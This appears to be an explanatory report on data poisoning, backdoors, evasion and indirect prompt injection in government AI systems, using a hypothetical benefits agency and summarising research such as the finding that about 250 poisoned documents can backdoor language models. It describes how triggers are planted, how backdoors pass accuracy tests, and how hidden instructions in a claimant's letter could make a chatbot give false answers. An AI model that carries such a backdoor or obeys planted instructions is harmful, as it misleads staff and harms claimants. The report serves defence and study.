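# Data poisoning and data integrity in government AI systems, and how they compare with data leaks

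## How data enters a government AI system, and what inbound and outbound threats are

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering data that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from, so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. The attack is possible because training software derives a model's decision rules from examples, and anyone who can change the examples can change the rules. Government agencies depend on a lot of data they did not create, such as vendors' training sets, public records, sensor readings, and the claims and letters that citizens send in. They also hold data that outsiders want, and an AI system creates new ways for that data to leak.

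### The entry points of one system

A hypothetical agency that pays a welfare benefit uses two AI tools. One is a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories. It scores every claim and sends suspicious ones to fraud investigators. The other is a chatbot that answers caseworkers' questions, such as what proof of income a self-employed claimant must supply. Data enters these tools at six points.

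Some of the data in the chatbot was added before the agency became a customer. The chatbot runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that a vendor has pretrained on text, most of it from the internet. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. Developers who need that much text scrape it from wherever they can, and in most cases no single body controls all of it. A dataset may be little more than a list of links to files on other people's servers. Website owners therefore decide what the vendor's chosen sources contain on the day of collection.

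The classifier learns from the agency's own records of past claims, each labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. Claimants wrote the claims, investigators supplied the labels, and anyone with write access to the database could alter both.

Fine-tuning data is a smaller, specialised set used to train an existing model further. The agency might have its chatbot fine-tuned on caseworkers' questions paired with answers written by experienced staff. The agency or its contractor assembles this set and can read all of it. Vendors also fine-tune models, often on answers and ratings from large numbers of people whom the agency never meets.

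The retrieval store is the collection of documents that the chatbot's software searches when a caseworker asks a question. The software passes the best matches to the model together with the question, so adding a new regulation to the store can change the answers without retraining the model. The agency runs the store but does not write everything in it. Besides regulations and manuals, the store may contain letters from claimants, reports from employers and pages copied from other organizations' websites.

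Live inputs are the new claims and uploaded documents that the classifier scores, and the questions that staff type. Claimants control what their claims contain, within the limits of the form.

Finally, data enters through user feedback, which includes the investigators' findings on flagged claims and the caseworkers' ratings of the chatbot's answers. If the agency retrains on this material, live input becomes training data, including what claimants enter on their forms.

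### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) placed the current US federal definitions of integrity, confidentiality and availability in Title 44 of the United States Code, without ranking the three. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and includes authenticity and nonrepudiation (a sender cannot later deny having sent something). Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, including protections for personal privacy and proprietary information. Availability means timely and reliable access to information and its use.

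Agencies apply these definitions through NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004), which took the same three objectives from FISMA of 2002. For each type of information, an agency assesses how much damage would result from unauthorised disclosure, from unauthorised modification or destruction, and from disruption of access. The potential impact is low if the adverse effect would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. Significant harm to individuals counts as moderate if it involves no loss of life or life-threatening injury, and high if it does.

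The three ratings are independent, and the standard gives examples of information whose ratings differ. Public information on an agency's web server has no confidentiality rating but rates moderate for integrity and availability. Extremely sensitive investigative files rate high for confidentiality and moderate for the other two. Sensor data at a power plant that serves a military installation needs no secrecy, but it rates high for integrity and availability.

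For each objective, a system takes the highest rating among its information types. NIST calls this rule the high-water mark. The illustrative ratings below show how the rule might apply to the benefits system. A real agency would start from NIST's published recommendations for particular types of information.

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy manuals already on the public website | Not applicable | Moderate | Low |
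| Claim records | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Fraud investigation files | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| System as a whole | High | Moderate | Moderate |

Anyone may read the policy manuals, so a security programme built around secrecy would leave them out. Yet a false sentence in a manual could reach every caseworker who asks the chatbot about the rule it describes. An agency might also justify a high integrity rating if a wrongly stopped payment could leave a sick claimant without medicine.

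The US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) applies the same three objectives to AI systems and to their input, training and output data. The exact ratings depend on the system's mission and the information it handles, and the guide recommends that owners review them at least at every re-authorisation. This is sensible for a retrieval store, because adding one new class of document can raise the rating of everything stored with it.

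FIPS 199 ratings measure only the consequences of a loss. To estimate risk, an agency has to combine them with information about threats and vulnerabilities, which affect how likely each kind of loss is. A high rating for confidentiality and a moderate one for integrity therefore do not show that leaks are the bigger danger.

### Inbound and outbound threats

An inbound threat is harm that enters an AI system through the data it takes in, during training or use. An outbound threat is harm from sensitive data leaving the agency through an AI system, by leak, theft or careless use. A caseworker who pastes a claimant's medical history into a public chatbot creates an outbound threat with no attacker involved.

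"Inbound" and "outbound" describe the direction in which data travels, whereas the legal terms describe the property that is lost. Inbound threats usually damage integrity, and outbound threats usually damage confidentiality. But an attacker can also feed a classifier so much bad data that staff stop using it, which is a loss of availability. A hidden instruction in an incoming document can also cause a chatbot to send out private data. Anyone counting incidents has to decide whether to classify that attack as inbound or outbound, since it involves both.

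A loss of confidentiality can also make a later integrity attack easier. Vassilev and colleagues explain that attackers who know the training data, the model's design or its parameters can mount stronger attacks than those who see only its answers. A leak of the fraud model's details would give attackers this advantage.

The legal definition of integrity fits the case of an intruder who edits stored claims, but it fits less well when a claimant submits misleading data on the official form. The agency asked for that data and stored it as submitted, so no one modified a record without authority. Vassilev and colleagues instead say that an integrity violation occurs when an attacker forces the system to perform against its intended objectives and produce the output the attacker wants. By that standard, the misleading claim counts if it makes the classifier err as the claimant intended, even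 though every access control worked.

### Five ways for data to go wrong

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks partly by what the attacker controls and partly by when the attack happens. Poisoning requires control over some of the training data. Availability poisoning makes a model worse overall, which usually shows up in ordinary accuracy measures. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few chosen cases, and a related form changes it for a whole subgroup, such as every claim that names a certain employer. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, called the trigger, appears. For example, the fraud model might score claims correctly except when the employer field contains a certain odd abbreviation, and then score those claims as legitimate.

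A backdoor attack requires some influence over both the training data and the later live input. Claimants in a benefits system may have both, because the same people submit claims year after year. They normally can't control the labels, although a corrupt investigator could. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning without control over the labels clean-label poisoning. They give the similar example of a malware-detection service, where attackers can submit files but the service decides which ones to label as malicious. Such attacks typically need more poisoned samples than attacks in which the attacker also sets the labels.

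In evasion, the taxonomy's term for manipulating live inputs, the attacker adjusts a claim until its score falls below the threshold for review, without changing the model. The attacker relies on patterns that the model has learned and that may mean nothing to a human reader. A forged payslip that would also deceive an experienced investigator is ordinary fraud. Evasion in the narrower sense uses an input that closely resembles the original but receives a different score. Evasion directly affects only that input, whereas poisoning affects later cases until someone repairs or replaces the model.

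In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions for the chatbot in a document, email or web page, and the model follows them when it processes the text. This works because language models receive data and instructions as one run of text, with no reliable marking of which is which. For example, a claimant's letter in the retrieval store could contain white text on a white background instructing the chatbot to tell staff that the claim has already passed review. The attacker doesn't need to use the chatbot, because when a caseworker asks an ordinary question, the software retrieves the letter and the chatbot gives the false answer.

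Researchers often speak of "poisoning" a retrieval store, although no model learns from the documents in it. The taxonomy classifies such attacks as indirect prompt injection, but a document may not need a hidden instruction, since a plausible false statement can be enough to mislead the system.

Vassilev and colleagues leave honest errors out of their taxonomy because no attacker causes them. For example, a clerk might enter a monthly income as a weekly one, or an investigator might close a case too early. Fraud labels also have a built-in source of error. If investigators examine only the claims that the classifier flags, the frauds it misses may go into the next training set as legitimate claims, and the model learns to miss them again.

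Data drift is a change over time in live data that makes a model less accurate without anyone attacking it. For example, a recession may bring in new kinds of claimant, or a new law may change what a normal claim looks like. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with partner agencies, gives the rule of thumb that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. This is reasonable for crude poisoning, but a targeted attack that alters a handful of decisions may not visibly change overall accuracy.

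The usual remedy for drift is to retrain on recent data, which can give an attacker a chance to poison the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe this in industrial control systems, where operators retrain attack detectors on data from the running plant. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector learns to classify them as normal and misses the real attack later. A fraud classifier that an agency retrains every year on recent claims has the same weakness in principle.

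### What a chief information officer answers for, and can inspect

Congress created the role of agency chief information officer (CIO) in stages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chief Information Officers (CIOs)* (2024), the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 required each agency to name a senior official for information management, a position later renamed CIO, and the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 aimed to improve how agencies invest in and manage information technology. Under current law, the CIO of a civilian agency reports directly to the agency's head, who delegates to the CIO the authority to ensure compliance with FISMA, including by appointing a senior official for information security. The CIO is therefore responsible for the integrity of the agency's information as much as its confidentiality.

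*Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* also requires protection for information that others collect or maintain on an agency's behalf, and for systems that contractors operate on its behalf. This requirement covers a contractor that hosts the benefits chatbot. It is much more doubtful that it covers the foundation model's pretraining data, since a vendor that scraped the web for a general product was hardly collecting information on behalf of one agency.

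This gap matters because most agencies buy large models and do not train them. Vassilev and colleagues say that developers in general commonly use third-party foundation models. They give no figure for government, but the data requirements alone make an ordinary benefits agency unlikely to build its own. Buying a model determines which entry points the CIO's staff can examine.

| Entry point | Who shapes the data | Main attack | What the agency can inspect |
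|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's pretraining data | Vendor and website owners | Poisoning | Usually only the vendor's assurances |
| Labelled records | Claimants, investigators, database staff | Poisoning | Records, labels and change logs |
| Fine-tuning data | Agency, contractor or vendor | Poisoning | All of its own set, little of the vendor's |
| Retrieval store | Agency staff and outside authors | Indirect prompt injection | Every document |
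| Live inputs | Claimants and staff | Evasion, indirect prompt injection | Each input, though often only after the decision |
| User feedback | Investigators and caseworkers | Poisoning at the next retraining | All of it, if the agency keeps it |

The table assumes that the agency trains its own fraud classifier. If it buys the classifier as well, perhaps one trained on other agencies' claims, it cannot see the labelled records either.

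Few developers of foundation models publish key details about their data sources, and an agency that buys a model cannot audit its weights (the numbers set in training) the way it can often audit open-source code. The agency also cannot count on fine-tuning with its own clean data to remove tampering that came with the model. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks in which a backdoor in a pretrained model survived the customer's fine-tuning.

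## Theory: what a small share of corrupted data can do to a model

Theorists usually treat data poisoning as a game between a defender, who trains a model, and an attacker, who adds records to the training data. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) sets out a version that fits the benefits agency's fraud classifier well.

### The game in symbols

The agency has a set C of n honest records. Each record is a pair (x, y), where x is the content of a claim and y is its label, fraudulent or legitimate. The attacker adds a set P of εn records, so ε (epsilon) is the attacker's budget as a share of the honest data. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the attacker may add 100 records.

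The agency cannot tell the two sets apart, so it trains on both. A model is a list of numbers, its parameters, for which theorists write θ (theta). The loss ℓ(θ; x, y) is a penalty that is small when the model scores claim x in line with its label y, and large when it does not. Training searches for the parameters with the smallest total penalty:

θ̂ = the θ that minimises the sum of ℓ(θ; x, y) over every record in C and P

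θ̂ is the model that the agency ends up with. The attacker chooses P to make L(θ̂) as large as possible, where L is the average loss on new claims. An attacker with another aim replaces L with another quantity, such as the number of one employer's false claims that the model scores as legitimate. Either way, the attacker must predict how the added records will change the trained model. An exact solution is intractable, according to *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), so practical attacks rely on approximations.

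Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training method and every honest record. Few real attackers know that much, but a defence that holds under this assumption does not depend on keeping the method or records secret. They also assume that the attacker can add records, giving insurance claims as an example of data that systems constantly collect, but cannot change existing ones. A corrupt database administrator could change existing records, so guarantees based on this assumption do not cover that kind of attacker.

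### Averages, caps and medians

The simplest model is a single number. Suppose the agency treats the average past claim as normal and reviews claims far above it. Its 10,000 honest claims average $400, for a total of $4 million. An attacker who wants to get larger claims through adds 100 false records of $10,000 each, which add $1 million to the total. The average becomes $5,000,000 ÷ 10,100, or about $495, so just under 1% of the records have raised it by almost a quarter.

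If the agency cuts every value above $1,000 down to $1,000 before averaging, and no honest claim exceeds that amount, the false records add only $100,000 to the total and the average rises to about $406. The median, the middle value of the sorted list, moves even less, because 100 extra records at the top shift the middle by only 50 places. If the honest claims are spread evenly between $200 and $600, neighbouring claims are 4 cents apart, so the median rises by $2.

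| Estimate of a normal claim | Honest data only | With 100 records of $10,000 | With 100 records of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $400 | $495 | $10,297 |
| Mean with values capped at $1,000 | $400 | $406 | $406 |
| Median | $400 | $402 | $402 |

Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad records that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives the breakdown point for the mean of N honest values as 1/(N + 1), so adding a single bad record is enough. For the median it is one half, the highest possible for any estimate that shifts along with the data.

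The cap is a crude form of an idea that the statistician Peter Huber published in 1964. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes his method, in which the penalty grows with the square of the deviation up to a threshold, and only in proportion to the deviation beyond it. Moving a record further past the threshold does not increase its influence on the estimate. Robust statistics generally limits the influence of every record in advance, so nobody has to know which ones are false.

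The protection is incomplete because an attacker who knows the cap can submit records of exactly $1,000. In a real agency, the cap would also distort some honest large claims. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that the median's error comes partly from sampling and partly from contamination. Collecting more honest data shrinks the sampling error, but the contamination error remains as long as the attacker's share of the data stays the same.

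Records with many fields are harder to protect. Honest records differ a little from their average in every field, and these differences add up. If each of p fields varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, a typical honest record lies about √p from that average. A filter must keep such records, so suppose it removes only those more than 2√p away. An attacker can place every false record just inside the limit and in the same direction. If 1% of the records are false, they move the overall average by about 0.02 standard deviations when p is 1, by 0.2 when p is 100 and by 2 when p is 10,000. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) explains that removing outliers and averaging the rest fails in high dimensions because individually harmless outliers have a strong joint effect. The median is hard to extend to many fields. If it is taken field by field, the error from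 contamination grows with the number of fields. A better version, Tukey's median, is infeasible to compute exactly in high dimensions.

### Why a backdoor passes an accuracy test

In the averaging example, 10,000 clean records dilute the effect of 100 false ones. A backdoor attacker avoids this dilution by putting false records in a part of the data that has no clean ones.

Suppose the fraud classifier adds up a weight for each feature of a claim and converts the total into a probability of fraud, so that a total of 3 means about 95% and a total of −3 about 5%. The attacker gets 40 records into the training data. Each resembles a typical fraud, with a total of 3, but is labeled "legitimate" and contains an odd abbreviation in the employer field that no honest claimant uses. These records produce a large loss, which training can reduce most easily by giving the abbreviation a strongly negative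 weight, say −6. Although the 40 records are only 0.4% of the data, no other record contains the abbreviation, so none counteracts this weight. A fraudster who enters the abbreviation can then lower a claim's total from 3 to −3. The weight has no effect on claims without the abbreviation.

A single poisoned record can be enough to plant a backdoor in some models. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* for an attacker who knows the size of the training set, the range of its values and the training method, but no individual record. The proof also requires access to the trained model's answers for linear regression, and a bound on how sharply the output changes near the poisoned record for neural networks. For a linear classifier, the poisoned record generally has to be larger when there are more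 honest records. If honest data does not vary at all in the direction the attacker uses, as with an abbreviation nobody else enters, the poisoned linear model behaves exactly like the clean one on ordinary inputs. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a defender would notice the record. A single extreme value would probably fail a basic range check, whereas 40 ordinary-looking claims might not.

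An agency normally checks a new model on validation data, labelled records that it kept out of training. The error it measures is

(1 − q) × error on claims without the trigger + q × error on claims with the trigger

where q is the share of validation claims that contain the trigger. If q is zero, the second term disappears and the backdoor has no effect on the result, even if it works every time. Suppose instead that one claim in 100,000 contains the trigger by chance. A validation set of 2,000 claims then has only about a 2% chance of including one, and a single extra mistake would lower measured accuracy by 0.05 percentage points.

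The common shortcut of setting aside a random fifth of the collected data for validation makes the test worse. About eight of the 40 poisoned records will land in the agency's validation set. They are falsely labelled "legitimate", and the backdoored model also classifies them as legitimate, so the test counts eight successes for the backdoor as correct decisions.

Theoretical work confirms that a model's accuracy on clean data can vary separately from the attack success rate, the share of triggered cases in which the model does what the attacker intended. In the simplified models that *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses, different quantities govern the two. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) shows that a backdoor is possible if and only if the type of model has spare capacity to memorise labels for unusual inputs while still classifying ordinary ones correctly.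 Large neural networks have a lot of this capacity. In experiments on language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data.

The agency could search for rare values and would probably find 40 records with the same odd abbreviation. It could also replace the free-text field with a list of approved employers. But a trigger may be a combination of ordinary values. A form with 30 fields and 10 possible values for each allows about 43,500 combinations of two values and 4 million combinations of three values, and many of these would be rare by chance.

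Poisoning attacks can still fail on real records. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, 2024) tested backdoors in models for predicting health insurance claims and detecting vehicle insurance fraud. The attacks worked well on models trained on one of the two datasets and poorly on models trained on the other.

### Damage, targets and labels

Availability poisoning tends to need more corrupted records than a targeted attack on a few cases, because it has to change the classifier's decisions on many ordinary claims even though most of the training data is clean. Some targeted attacks use no trigger. The attacker may instead add records that closely resemble one particular future claim, so that the model misjudges that claim without any alteration to it.

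The choice of labels affects how much poison the attacker needs. In the example above, the model initially gives each falsely labelled fraud a 95% probability of being fraud, but the label counts as 0%. With the usual loss for this kind of classifier, the record's pull on the abbreviation's weight is proportional to the gap between prediction and label, here 0.95. A correctly labelled poison record would be a legitimate claim that contains the abbreviation. If the model already gives that claim a 5% probability of being fraud, the gap is 0.05 and the pull is about one-nineteenth as strong. This helps explain why attacks with correct labels typically need more records. The attacker can narrow the difference by choosing legitimate claims that look suspicious, because the pull at a predicted probability of 50% is ten times as strong as at 5%. If the agency misses a fraud and records it as legitimate,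 the claimant gets the full pull of a false label without bribing an investigator.

### A bound on the damage after outlier removal

A defence that withstands known attacks may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore looked for a limit that holds for every choice of P. Their defender first discards records outside an allowed region F and then trains on the rest. One of their filters removes records too far from the average of their class. The other measures distance only along the line between the two class averages, where a shift changes the classification most.

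Their argument has four steps:

1. The model's average loss on new claims is close to its average loss on the honest training records. This requires a dataset large enough, and a model constrained enough, that training does not merely memorise the records.
2. Adding the loss on the poisoned records can only increase the total, because a loss is never negative. The loss on the combined data is therefore an upper limit for the loss on the honest data.
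3. The filter may discard some honest records too. The argument treats them as if they had stayed, which is reasonable only if losing them barely changes the model.
4. The defender picks the model with the smallest combined loss, so the combined loss of any other model is also an upper limit. For a given model, the worst attack consists of εn copies of the allowed record with the highest loss.

The worst-case loss is therefore, approximately, no greater than

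average loss on honest records + ε × highest loss of any record in F

for any model that one cares to insert. For example, with an honest loss of 0.05, a 3% budget and a highest allowed loss of 2, the limit is 0.11. If the filter lets through records with a loss of 10, the limit is 0.35. An algorithm lowers the limit by alternating between finding the worst allowed record and adjusting the model to it. The records it finds along the way also form a real attack, which shows how close the limit is to what an attacker can achieve.

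Steinhardt and colleagues applied the method to linear classifiers. They first gave the filter the true class averages, which no real defender knows. On two image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of dogs and fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. The corresponding upper limits were 7% and 10%. On IMDB film reviews, with 89,527 distinct words as features, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The many irrelevant words let the attacker build harmful records that still passed the filter.

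They then had the filter calculate the class averages from the poisoned data, as a real agency would have to. The digit classifier remained safe with up to 5% poison, but with 30% its error rose from 1% to 40%. The filter used an ordinary mean, so it had the same weakness as the mean in the claims example: the poison moved the class averages, and the allowed region moved with them. Koh and colleagues later designed attacks against five common filters and raised the error on the film reviews to 29% with 3% poison. One method placed false records close together so that filters that remove isolated records would miss them.

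The bound has limited use for a working agency. It requires a convex loss, meaning one with no false low points where training can get stuck, so it does not apply to neural networks. It also has to be computed on clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system. And it limits only the average loss, so a model with a backdoor that affects one claim in 100,000 can still meet a 7% limit on error. Certified defences cover individual cases by guaranteeing that a stated number of poisoned records cannot change a given prediction.

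### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

In the game above, an honest agency trains on bad data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a dishonest trainer, who may have good data. In its example, a bank hires a firm to train a loan classifier and confirms the classifier's accuracy on held-out applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The firm can sell these changes to applicants. A benefits agency that pays a contractor to train its fraud classifier runs the same risk.

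One of their theorems concerns an auditor who can submit inputs and read the answers but cannot look inside the model. The trainer adds a checker for digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the model's normal answer if the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered model's answer differs from the original's. The proof works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. An auditor who could inspect the model's internals might notice the checker, because this construction does not hide it.

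A stronger theorem holds even if an auditor has all the model's weights and the training data. It applies to certain networks with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and stays fixed. The trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, making them follow a secret pattern. To tell these numbers from genuinely random ones, the auditor would need an efficient way to solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers consider these problems hard enough to base new encryption methods on them. If they are right, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one.

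This result covers a narrow class of models. Developers usually adjust all of a network's weights during training, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the hidden pattern would survive that. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can also obtain the secret key by subtracting one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends undetectability to some deep networks, again with a random first layer that training does not change. Unlike the earlier backdoor, this one makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that, for the lattice-based construction of 2022, an outsider can efficiently find stronger manipulations without the key.

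An agency could prevent tampering with the random numbers by supplying them itself and requiring proof that the contractor ran the agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such proofs are expensive and that the approach is much harder to apply when the contractor also provides the expertise and designs the procedure.

The theorems assume an attacker who can choose the model's random numbers or build a signature checker into it. Someone who only submits claims can do neither, so the theorems do not show that ordinary poisoning is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably be detectable, because statistical methods can pick up the traces that poisoned records leave.

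Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a further reason to separate the two cases. If an attacker installs a secret trigger rule using only the labels of poisoned records, the training procedure must have learned that rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same procedure. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, poisoning cannot install it. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's models applied it to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

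This protection is limited. It does not cover cases where the attacker has optimised the content of the poisoned data, and not just its label, to carry the secret. The defender also needs full access to the model and a representative set of inputs known to contain or lack the trigger. An agency that has no reason to suspect a backdoor won't have such a set, and would normally get one only from attack exercises or from investigating an incident.

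## Laboratory experiments on poisoned training data

In theory, adding clean data to a training set does little to weaken a backdoor if the clean data never contains the trigger. This matters for foundation models because their training sets keep growing. Researchers who poisoned pretraining data used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, often 0.1%. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, that is a billion tokens, or about 600,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Few attackers could plant that much text, so the largest models seemed safest.

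Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training sets.

### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

The team trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had recommended for efficient training, so the largest model processed more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. Each document began with a short piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several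 hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Souly and colleagues detected gibberish using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. A perplexity of 100 means roughly that the average token had a probability of 1%. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

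The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The share for the largest model is

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

which is about one token in 620,000. The table gives the share for each size. Its last column shows approximate values from the charts in Anthropic's own account of the study.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
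|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The attack worked at every model size. It had the weakest effect on the smallest model, where poison made up the largest share of the data. If dilution weakened the attack, that model should have been affected most. With 500 documents, the final rise was between about 355 and 460 at all four sizes. With only 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

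The charts also show when the backdoor appeared. Perplexity started to climb in the two largest models after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. In the smallest model, the climb started after roughly 150 to 250, whether the researchers trained it on half, all or double the usual amount of clean text.

Models learn to produce gibberish easily, so the team tried a second backdoor, whose trigger makes the model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training from a half-finished copy of Pythia, an open-source model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, regardless of how much clean data they processed between those samples. One backdoored version scored within a percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks.

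The number of poisoned samples needed varies between attacks. Training software adjusts a model after each batch of samples. When the researchers used batches of only poisoned samples, the German backdoor took four batches, or about 4,000 samples. Spreading the poison more thinly reduced the number. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data, which a few dense batches do not provide. The number for a given attack is "near-constant" in the sense that it hardly changes as the clean data grows, but 250 documents are not enough for every attack.

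Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds in much larger models. The NIST taxonomy's example of a large model has 520 billion parameters, 40 times as many as the largest model in the experiment. In its 11 trillion training tokens, 250 documents would make up about one token in 26 million. Anthropic says it is also unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules, which earlier researchers had found harder to implant than gibberish.

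Anthropic also argues that getting a page into a vendor's dataset is harder for an attacker than producing enough documents, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer. This is a fair argument against reading too much into the figure of 250, but the experiment still removes one reason to think that the size of a training set protects a model.

### Overall quality still depends on the share

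An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces a different problem. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained poisoned and clean language models of the same design on the same number of tokens and compared their perplexity on clean text. The results approximately followed the formula

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity and ε is the poisoned share of the data. C and a depend on the model's size and on how far training has progressed. Here the share matters, so extra clean data does dilute the poison. Halder and colleagues had to use larger shares than researchers who study backdoors.

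They also proved that the exponent a would normally equal 2 if the training objective changed smoothly with the share of poison and training had reached its best point. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers. Their explanation resembles the problem with capping values before averaging. Useful information sits partly in rare, extreme examples, so a tight cap discards some of it, while a loose cap gives poison more influence. In their mathematical model, the best compromise leads to an exponent below 2, so damage falls more slowly than expected as the share of poison shrinks. They offer this only as a hypothesis about real language models.

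This does not conflict with the finding on document counts, because Halder and colleagues measured ordinary text without any trigger.

### Fewer than a hundred examples in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Each training set contained ordinary questions with helpful answers, harmful questions with refusals, and an equal number of poisoned examples, which paired a harmful question and the trigger with a harmful answer. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack required.

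They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the backdoor that makes the model switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest. In formulas the researchers fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely changes over this range. They warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well.

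*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar number. The training set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those 4,500 examples (2%) raised the attack success rate above 90% on prompts with the trigger, while the rate stayed near zero on prompts without the trigger.

The success of an attack depends partly on the order of the training data and on the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth on GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate on Llama to almost zero. When they came last, at least 100 poisoned examples worked very well at a constant learning rate but failed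 when the researchers reduced the rate towards the end of training, as developers often do.

One of the poisoned Llama models shows how misleading an accuracy test can be. Of its 1,000 training examples, 100 were poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it. The researchers then gave it 100 multiple-choice science questions and compared it with two other versions:

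| Version of the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 95% |
| After fine-tuning on clean data | 50% |
| After fine-tuning on data with 10% poison | 75% |

Fine-tuning itself caused most of the drop in scores, partly because the models had been trained to give free-form answers and often failed to name the letter of the right option. The poisoned model scored higher than the other fine-tuned model, so an agency choosing between them on this test would have picked the one with the backdoor. The researchers think the poisoned model did better because its training data was more varied.

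### Whether poison survives later training

Before releasing a pretrained model, vendors put it through post-training, which turns a system that continues text into an assistant that answers questions and refuses dangerous ones. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on good answers. Many vendors then use a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. A backdoor planted in web text has to survive post-training to reach an agency.

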